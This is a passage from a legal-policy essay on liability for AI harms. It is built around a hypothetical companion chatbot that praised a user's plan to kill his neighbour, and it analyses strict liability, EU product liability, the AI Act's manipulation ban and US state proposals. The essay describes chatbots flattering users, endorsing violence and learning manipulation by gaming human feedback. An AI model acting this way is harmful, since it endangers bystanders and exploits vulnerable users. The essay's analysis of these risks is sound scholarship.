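The family would probably lose on these factors. The *Restatement (Third)* excludes any activity in common use from strict liability, and it treats supplying electricity as common even though few companies do it. That weakens any argument that running a chatbot is uncommon because few companies do it. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do. This reasoning fits a new model with unpredictable abilities better than it fits the companion chatbot, because the tester had counted the endorsements and estimated the cost of the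 fix.

The user's crime is another obstacle. A blaster causes the explosion himself, whereas a gun shop sells a weapon that someone else may misuse. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most detailed published case against strict liability for AI, points out that courts have generally refused to apply this doctrine to sellers of dangerous things. The family could answer that the company never handed the chatbot over and was still running the software when it praised the plan.

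A legislature could limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exclude praising a murder plan. Ramakrishnan doubts that this limit would work even for hacking, where a court would have to decide whether it covers attacking a power grid unaided, finding flaws in complex code, and finding flaws in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to separate these abilities is to ask how much risk each creates and what justifies that risk, as courts already do under negligence law.

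### Treating an AI system like an employee

Respondeat superior, the rule that employers are liable for what employees do at work, is a form of vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong. In civil law, the employer is liable even if it chose and trained the employee well, but only if the employee did something wrong.

Ayres and Balkin compare people who use AI programs to employers and others who act through agents. If a court treated the chatbot's praise like an employee's carelessness, the company would be liable regardless of what the manager knew. It would still be liable if the fix had failed to catch the praise.

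A Rhode Island bill takes a similar approach. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) explains that he helped design it for cases such as an AI agent that secretly steals people's identities after a user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong, and if neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The condition about users fits the companion chatbot poorly, because after weeks of praise the user could foresee more of it, and the company might therefore escape liability.

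Ramakrishnan objects that vicarious liability depends too much on how the software works. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, it resembles a careless professional, but if it repeated an error from a database its developer had attached, it may have been as careful as it could be. The developer would then escape vicarious liability despite having supplied the bad data. The rule also would not naturally cover a model that people download and run themselves, because an employer is not responsible for a former trainee.

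### Enterprise liability, insurance and funds

Under enterprise liability, a business pays for the injuries its activities cause as an ordinary cost, like rent. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes applying it to physical injuries from AI on three conditions. The company must be able to avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else whom liability can influence. Consumers must have little financial reason to avoid the danger, which Logue thinks is usually true because their health insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI. The remaining risk must be insurable, unlike the risk of a market crash, which hits everyone at once.

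The companion chatbot seems to meet these conditions. The user could have prevented the killing at no cost, but the threat of a civil suit is unlikely to deter a man who is already risking life in prison. The neighbour, who was not a consumer, could do even less than a consumer to avoid the danger. A murder by one user does not normally make a murder by another more likely, so an insurer can spread the cost.

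Logue would replace lawsuits over these injuries with a federal scheme like workers' compensation, in which officials award fixed benefits. The family would probably get its money sooner. But it could not sue for punitive damages, and the tester's report might never become public.

An industry could also pay into a common fund. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as models. A small tax on each dose pays for the US vaccine scheme. A flat tax on chatbots would compensate victims, but a company would pay the same with or without the fix. To encourage safety, the tax would have to reflect each company's record of attacks, and the companion chatbot company has never compiled one.

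Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many victims already have health insurance. If companies must insure against the same injuries, they will raise prices, and customers will pay twice for overlapping cover. This objection is serious where the likely victims are a product's own customers, but weaker where the victim is a neighbour who never bought anything from the company.

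### Weil's proposals and Ramakrishnan's answer

Weil thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they followed established safety practices. A court might therefore examine the missing fix but not the decision to tune a companion for lonely people to lengthen sessions. Strict liability would make the company weigh that decision too, because it would pay for the resulting harm. Weil considers this especially important for bystanders like the neighbour, who can't switch to a competitor as a dissatisfied user can.

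His other proposal concerns disasters so large that no company could pay for them. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his work, explains that such disasters may account for most of the expected harm from AI. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could still bankrupt the company responsible. Weil would therefore charge companies for the risk in advance, by adding punitive damages to smaller cases that reveal it. In simplified form, the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives each victim

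$$\text{punitive damages} = N \times \frac{C}{C_T}$$

Here $C$ is the victim's ordinary compensation, $C_T$ is the total compensation that the system is expected to generate, and $N$ is the expected cost of the harm that nobody could compensate. Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of such harm, so $N$ is $1 billion, and $C_T$ is $150 million. A victim with a $15 million loss would receive $100 million in punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation, and all the punitive awards would add up to $N$. To reduce that total, a company would have to make the disaster less likely, because preventing small accidents alone would not lower it.

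American law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. Weil therefore expects that changing this would require legislation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), he also discusses compulsory insurance and paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. He accepts that his approach would work poorly if companies expected disasters to happen without smaller accidents first.

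The formula would add little in the companion chatbot example, because an insurer can cover a single killing. It would matter more if the same flaw might lead the chatbot to encourage someone planning to release a deadly virus.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law is broader than Weil describes. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find a company negligent for releasing an AI system at all. Ramakrishnan doubts that jurors would sympathize with a company that released a dangerous system and then said nobody could have predicted what it did.

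Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. When a system clearly malfunctions, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, as it might if a barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. One of his examples closely resembles the suit over Soelberg's killing of his mother. Under this rule, the neighbour's family could probably reach a jury without the tester's report. His remaining disagreement with Weil is mostly about whether a company that can prove it was careful should still be liable, as Weil proposes.

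### Who pays, and how much care the company takes

Suppose again that each attack costs $15 million, and that one endorsement in 500 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The expected harm is then $18 million a year without the fix and $1.8 million with it:

$$600 \times \frac{1}{500} \times 15 = 18 \qquad\quad 60 \times \frac{1}{500} \times 15 = 1.8$$

A company that pays for all the harm will spend $6 million on the fix to save $16.2 million. If only one endorsement in 5,000 leads to an attack, the harm without the fix is $1.8 million, so the company will skip the fix and compensate the victims.

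A negligence rule leads to the same choices if courts apply it perfectly. Courts would compare costs as they do in the design defect claim, and would find the company negligent for omitting the fix at the higher rate but not at the lower one. The table gives expected amounts per year.

| Attack rate | Rule | Does the company buy the fix? | Company pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Negligence | Yes | $6 million | $1.8 million |
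| 1 in 500 | Strict liability | Yes | $7.8 million | Nothing |
| 1 in 5,000 | Negligence | No | Nothing | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | Strict liability | No | $1.8 million | Nothing |

In this example, strict liability shifts $1.8 million a year in losses from victims to the company without changing how careful the company is. It would have more effect on care if courts overlooked precautions that the company could identify itself. It could also encourage testing, since a company that had to pay anyway would gain less from not knowing about a danger. Ramakrishnan thinks this benefit would be only partial, because damaging documents could still lead to punitive damages.

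The calculation assumes that victims' families can prove causation. If only one family in four could do so, the company's expected liability at the higher attack rate would be $4.5 million without the fix and $450,000 with it. The fix would save about $4 million but cost $6 million, so the company would not buy it. Families could realistically fail to prove causation, because a chat log may not show whether the user would have killed anyway.

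Damages must also match the harm. If courts awarded $5 million for each attack instead of $15 million, the fix would save the company only $5.4 million in compensation, and the company would skip it. If courts awarded far too much, the company might pay for precautions that cost more than the harm they prevented.

Finally, the company must be able to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Spending another $40 million on safety would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm by $1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so under strict liability the extra safety would reduce its expected losses by only $25 million, less than the safety would cost. Under a negligence rule, the same spending would reduce its expected losses by $50 million if the court accepted the extra safety as reasonable care,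 because the developer would then not be liable at all.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous abilities. Before training or releasing a system, a company would have to convince an insurer that the system was safe enough to cover. But insurers are poised to exclude some or all uses of AI from policies at the next renewal, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Weil and Arnold (2025) also point out, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance without liability probably will not make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

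Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power law to propose strict liability with a cap and compulsory insurance. A cap makes a risk easier to insure, but somebody else must bear the losses above it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would reserve strict, limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, so that liability would not cover the neighbour's death.

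### Useful products, the killer's guilt and free speech

Strict liability could discourage useful products because a company pays for all the harm it causes but is not paid for all the good it does. If a chatbot helps a worried parent judge a safe dose of medicine, society may gain far more than the subscription fee. If another user takes an overdose after reading the same answer, a strictly liable company pays for the death. Ramakrishnan expects companies to respond by making their chatbots "clam up" too often. Some might abandon the consumer market for business customers, who are less likely to be in a mental-health crisis.

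Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that governments subsidize beneficial kinds of AI development instead of excusing the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a company's incentive to block a particular answer, and that no government could price every useful answer separately. He is right about medical information, where the same words help one person and hurt another. His objection is much weaker for companion chatbots, because hardly anyone benefits from being told that a plan to kill a neighbour is brave.

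The law can hold both the killer and the company liable, despite the further objection that the killer is the main wrongdoer. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court still held the businesses that stored the explosives strictly liable, because break-ins of this kind were a known danger. A chatbot company would have a better case for leniency, since very few of its conversations end in violence.

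A court could recognize the killer's greater guilt by dividing the damages. If it assigned him 80% and the company paid only its own share, the company's yearly liability at one attack per 500 endorsements would fall from $18 million to $3.6 million, which is less than the fix costs. The victim's family would also lose most of its compensation, because a murderer in prison can rarely pay. Making the company pay in full, with a right to recover the killer's share from him, avoids both problems but leaves the company paying for most of his crime.

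The constitutional objection is the hardest to answer. If a chatbot's words are protected speech, holding a company liable for them without fault is probably unconstitutional. *Gertz* forbids states to impose liability without fault even for defaming a private individual. *Smith v. California* struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents, because booksellers would then tend to sell only books they had inspected. A strictly liable AI company would be in much the same position.

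Supporters could limit strict liability to chatbot statements that encourage violence against a particular person, which have little value as speech. The company might then have only modest reason to block other conversations. With the fix in place and one attack per 500 endorsements, its remaining liability would be $1.8 million a year, or 4.5 cents per user. If blocking every conversation about anger cost more than that in lost business, the company would save money by allowing them and paying the liability. Fear of a single very large verdict could still make it more cautious than its average liability alone would. A flat tax for a compensation fund would remove that fear, because the company would pay the same whatever its chatbot said, but it would also remove the financial reason to install the fix.

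## Statutes that remove or lower the intent requirement

Many of the doubts about suing or prosecuting the company in the companion chatbot example arise because courts have to apply old rules to new software. Legislators can write new rules, and since 2024 lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have passed or proposed several for AI. Few of these require proof that anyone meant harm.

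| Law | Status | Mental state required of the company | What else someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026 | None | A defect that caused the harm, with some help from presumptions |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | No intent to harm, but the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative or fall into another listed category | A distorted decision, and significant harm that happened or was reasonably likely |
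| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Everything the underlying claim requires |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None for most duties | A breach of a listed duty that caused an injury |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | None, or carelessness, depending on the claim | A defect or careless design that caused the harm |
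| Florida's proposed crime | No bill text as of 8 September 2026 | Not specified | That an AI system took part in a crime |

### Europe's new product liability rules

The broadest of these laws is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces a directive from 1985, and each of the 27 member states must write it into national law. A correction in May 2026 moved its starting date one day earlier. A chatbot launched before that date stays under the old rules unless its maker modifies it substantially, for example with an update that changes how it performs and makes it more dangerous. American companies that sell in Europe are liable too, and a victim can also sue their European importer or representative.

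If the user and his neighbour lived in an EU country that had adopted the new rules, the neighbour's family would not have to argue about whether software can be a product. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes clear that it can, even when people access it over the internet. But the preamble excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, and the company would argue that its chatbot's praise was information.

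The company could cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. The Court held under the old directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The family could reasonably answer that an AI system, unlike a newspaper column, has behaviour that can be designed. Under the preamble, people may expect algorithms "designed in such a way as to prevent hazardous product behaviour", and endorsing violence in 600 conversations a year looks like hazardous behaviour.

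A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls. A company that lets its chatbot keep learning from users is therefore liable for what the chatbot learns. Under negligence law, a company can argue that nobody could have foreseen its software's behaviour. Under these rules, according to the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

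The company could still try to prove that the defect was impossible to discover. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the company knew, so declining to test a product does not help a company use this defence. The companion chatbot company could not use it, because one tester found the pattern by reading old conversations.

### Disclosure and presumptions

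American plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal documents before trial, but in much of Europe claimants have had far less access. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order disclosure, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile a new document from records it already holds. The neighbour's family could therefore ask for the tester's report and a count of endorsements. They could not get the number of attacks, because the company has no data on them.

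The law firm Reed Smith's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. An email asking the company's own lawyer about the rejected fix might therefore have to be disclosed too.

The court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose what it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes. A chatbot's praise for a murder plan might count as an obvious malfunction, and confiding in a companion chatbot is a foreseeable use because the product is made for that. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

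Causation would still be difficult to prove. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect, judging mainly by similar cases. Too few killings have been linked to chatbots for a court to call murder a typical result of flattery. The court can also presume causation if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is "likely". The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company would reply that the difficulty here is in establishing why the killer acted, which has little to do with the software's complexity.

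It is also unclear how much easier "likely" is to prove. German courts normally require a judge to be fully convinced, so the presumption might only give a German family the more-likely-than-not standard that an American family already has. In the invented figures used earlier, the missing fix had a 15% chance of changing the outcome for a user in the higher-risk group, which a court would hardly consider likely.

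The directive helps the victim's family more on the question of the killer's guilt, because a court may not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act contributed to the harm. The European Parliament and Council had in mind cases like a hacker who exploits a security flaw, but the rule has no exception for murder. If the family proved that the defect was a cause of the death, the company could not shift 80% of the damages to a prisoner with no money. It could still argue that the killer's decision broke the chain of causation, a question the directive leaves largely to national law.

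Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. A widow's own psychiatric illness would be covered only if national law lets relatives claim for the effects of someone else's death.

Supporters argue that a manufacturer knows how its product works and an injured person usually does not. The European Parliament and Council gave the same reason for easing the burden of proof. German businesses expect the change to raise their costs. *Product liability extended*, a guide from Germany's chambers of commerce (DIHK), predicts more litigation and notes that the new rules do not cap liability. Germany's existing law limits compensation to €85 million when one defect injures many people. Compensation for a single killing would not come near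 that limit, but compensation for a flaw that made a popular chatbot encourage violence everywhere might exceed it.

### Late and uneven implementation

By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted only three countries that had written the EU Product Liability Directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more, including Germany, had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament had held a first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). In November, Austria still had no government bill, and Bulgaria's draft had not reached its parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

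An EU directive binds governments, not private companies, so in a country that missed the deadline, the family could not rely on it directly against the chatbot company. The judge would still have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the family might be able to sue the state for its delay.

The finished national laws will also differ, although the directive generally forbids rules stricter or looser than its own. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let companies argue that a defect was undiscoverable, a ban the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, and courts may have to decide whether they were allowed to.

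The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It abandoned the directive in early 2025, leaving product liability as the main EU route to compensation without proof of fault, as Wolf Theiss notes. The directive would have let courts presume that a company's fault led to its AI system's output, but claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The family in the companion chatbot example would have gained little, because the presumption would have covered the link between the missing fix and the praise, which is fairly easy to prove, but not the much harder link between the praise and the killing.

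### "The objective, or the effect"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before anyone gets hurt and bans a few uses outright. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else, such as a neighbour.

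"Objective" here means an aim. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort behaviour. Under that wording, the companion chatbot company could have argued that it aimed for longer sessions and good ratings, and that any distortion was accidental. The final text adds "or the effect", so that defence fails. Under the Act's preamble, the company also need not have intended significant harm.

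A manipulative technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative, so the company could argue that nobody chose to manipulate this user. The Commission's 2025 guidelines take a broader view, recognizing that a system can learn to manipulate during training, even by gaming human feedback, without anyone having planned it. Williams and colleagues observed this in their experiments with simulated users. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge could decide that "purposefully" excludes manipulation nobody intended.

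A regulator would probably find it easier to act against the company over the pattern of 600 endorsements than over this killing. The user already hated his neighbour, so it is uncertain whether the chatbot led him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. Ordinary flattery may also fall short of manipulation, because a companion that tells lonely people what they want to hear can be bad for them without impairing their judgment as seriously as the Act requires.

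A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It has the same "objective, or the effect" wording and omits the word "purposefully". But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness alone may not be enough, though a user with a serious mental illness might qualify.

The maximum fine for breaking these bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of the money goes to victims, but a family bringing a product liability case could try to argue that the ban is a mandatory safety requirement, so a chatbot that breaches it is presumed defective.

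### California's two statutes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant in a civil suit who developed, modified or used an AI system, such as a chatbot's maker, from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) raises concerns about critical errors by automated systems in settings such as self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and home security. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was also thinking of chatbots. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

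The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it does seem narrow. The statute does not make any claim easier to prove, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The companion chatbot company could not deny responsibility on the ground that the chatbot came up with the praise by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a murder, that the user would have killed his neighbour anyway and that the user deserves most of the blame. A lawyer could present much of the forbidden argument as evidence about foreseeability.

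AB 316 prevents the evasion that Gervais and Nay fear, in which everyone involved blames the software's autonomy. The user also "used" artificial intelligence, so he could not raise that defense either if the family sued him. But the statute applies only to civil actions, so the manager's lawyer could still make that argument to the jury in a criminal trial.

SB 243, which California's governor signed on the same day, regulates companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

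A claimant under SB 243 does not have to prove intent, but the neighbour's family could not sue under it. The procedure it requires covers people who may harm themselves, not people who threaten others, and its protections for minors do not apply because the user was an adult. Legislators removed a provision from the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use. That provision came closer to addressing the companion chatbot's real problem, an objective based on ratings and session length.

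Legislators could extend SB 243 to threats against named people by adding a sentence or two. The company would then need something like the tester's fix, and if it didn't have one, the family could sue without debating what a reasonable company would have done. The family would still have to prove that the violation caused the death. A rule about content would also be open to a First Amendment challenge, though a requirement to refer people to help restricts less speech than a ban on discussing violence.

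### Congress, other states and federal override

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. A claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly or gave inadequate warnings, or that the system was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use. For a design claim, the claimant would generally have to show a reasonable alternative design, as the *Restatement (Third)* requires. The neighbour's family could offer the tester's fix as that alternative. The bill would help them most by settling that a chatbot is a product, but Congress cannot remove a First Amendment defence by statute.

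States have considered similar ideas. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that more than 70 organizations have endorsed a model state bill that would treat chatbots as products, set liability standards and let an attorney general write safety rules. By contrast, Tangermann's *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* reports that OpenAI supported a bill to shield companies from liability for "critical harms", including mass death. Such a shield would matter most in the disasters that worry Weil, and would probably make no difference in a case where one neighbour is killed.

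A penalty for each harmful reply would not require proof that the reply led to an attack. Government Technology's *Ohio Lawmakers Seek Penalties When Chatbots Promote Self-Harm* (2025) describes a bill that would let Ohio's attorney general seek up to $50,000 per violation from AI companies. Suppose such a law also covered encouragement to harm other people, and 3.5% of the companion chatbot's users lived in Ohio, roughly the state's share of the US population. Those users would receive about 21 of the 600 endorsements, so the company would risk up to about $1.05 million a year in penalties. The fix would cost about $210,000 for those users, at 15 cents each. The company would install it in Ohio, but the law would give it no reason to protect people in other states.

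This is a fair argument for a single national rule, and technology companies add that 50 different sets of rules are expensive to follow. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for AI to be regulated only at the federal level. Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026) reported that a Florida bill on children's use of AI conflicted with the order. But only Congress or a court can override a state statute, so the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws.

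Opponents of a federal override argue that removing state rules without replacing them would leave victims worse off. The AI LEAD Act would avoid this, because it would override only state laws that conflict with it and would let states set stricter rules.

### Florida's proposed crime

A proposal by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, would help prosecutors most. On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier, whose office is already criminally investigating OpenAI, called for criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the law would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*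 (2026) reports that the law could extend to social media companies and would focus on the AI system's own words and actions.

Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The law's effect would depend almost entirely on which mental state it required. If prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company intended the crime, the new offence would add little to Florida's existing law on accomplices. If they had to prove recklessness, a jury could convict the companion chatbot company because its manager disregarded the tester's report. If they had to prove only that the chatbot encouraged the killing, the company would be guilty even if it had installed the fix and this endorsement was one of the 60 that got through.

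FOX 13 quotes Uthmeier as saying that companies "design, they control, and they significantly profit from these AI chatbots", which is an argument for liability regardless of intent. But his investigators are also asking about intent. According to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026), their questions about executives include "What intentionality was there?" and how aware the executives were of the crimes.

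American law sometimes convicts people without proof of a guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rodents had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He was not at the warehouse, but he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250, far less than the penalties Florida proposes. Because an AI system's output is words, a Florida court might also strike down an offence that required no mental state under *Smith v. California*, the case about booksellers. An offence that required recklessness, the level that *Counterman* set for threats, would be more likely to survive.

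The penalties suit companies better than those in the Ford and PG&E cases. They include payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of business in the state. A monitor could insist on the fix, and losing every customer in Florida would cost a large chatbot company much more than a $30,000 fine. Suspension would also cut off users who had done nothing wrong and might rely on the chatbot.

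Perry reports that nobody had drafted the bill by 8 September. According to CBS News, legislators would not consider it before their regular session in March unless someone called a special session. An earlier, milder Florida bill on companion chatbots, which would have treated violations as unfair trade practices, died in committee on 13 March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026).

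### Endangerment offences

A prosecutor who charged reckless endangerment under the *Model Penal Code* would not have to prove that the chatbot's praise led to the killing. The offence also does not require a particular victim. For example, a man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge without looking endangers whoever is driving underneath.

The manager released the new version in a single act, so a court could consider the combined risk from all the endorsements it would produce. At one attack per 500 endorsements, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 70%, and at one per 5,000 it would be about 11%. Even 11% seems a substantial risk to take with someone's life for the sake of longer sessions. But the prosecutor would have to prove the rate, or at least a minimum rate, beyond a reasonable doubt, and the company has no figures. The prosecutor would also have to prove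 that the manager was aware of the risk of attacks, not just of the endorsements.

Some states require more. In New York, felony endangerment requires a grave risk of death and "depraved indifference to human life". A manager who weighed a warning and decided badly probably did not show such indifference. The lesser offence is a misdemeanour, and critics could reasonably say that a small fine would trivialize a decision that led to a death. Still, a conviction for endangerment would describe the manager's conduct more accurately than a conviction for murder, because the manager accepted a danger but did not want anyone to die.

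A legislature could write a more specific offence, modelled on consumer law. Companies that learn of a serious hazard in a consumer product must promptly tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. In 2023 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted two executives, Simon Chu and Charley Loh, of willfully failing to report that their companies' dehumidifiers could catch fire. Each received a prison sentence of more than three years. Prosecutors did not have to show that either man wanted a fire. A similar duty for chatbots would have required the company to send the tester's findings to a regulator, and a manager who deliberately concealed them could go to prison even if no user attacked anyone.

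Such an offence would give companies another reason not to test. A negligence standard would remove that reason, but it might fall below the recklessness that the First Amendment requires for threats if the offence concerned what a chatbot said. Legislators could avoid both problems by making it an offence to release a companion chatbot without first testing how it responds to users who threaten someone. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the company skipped the test, whatever the chatbot later said.
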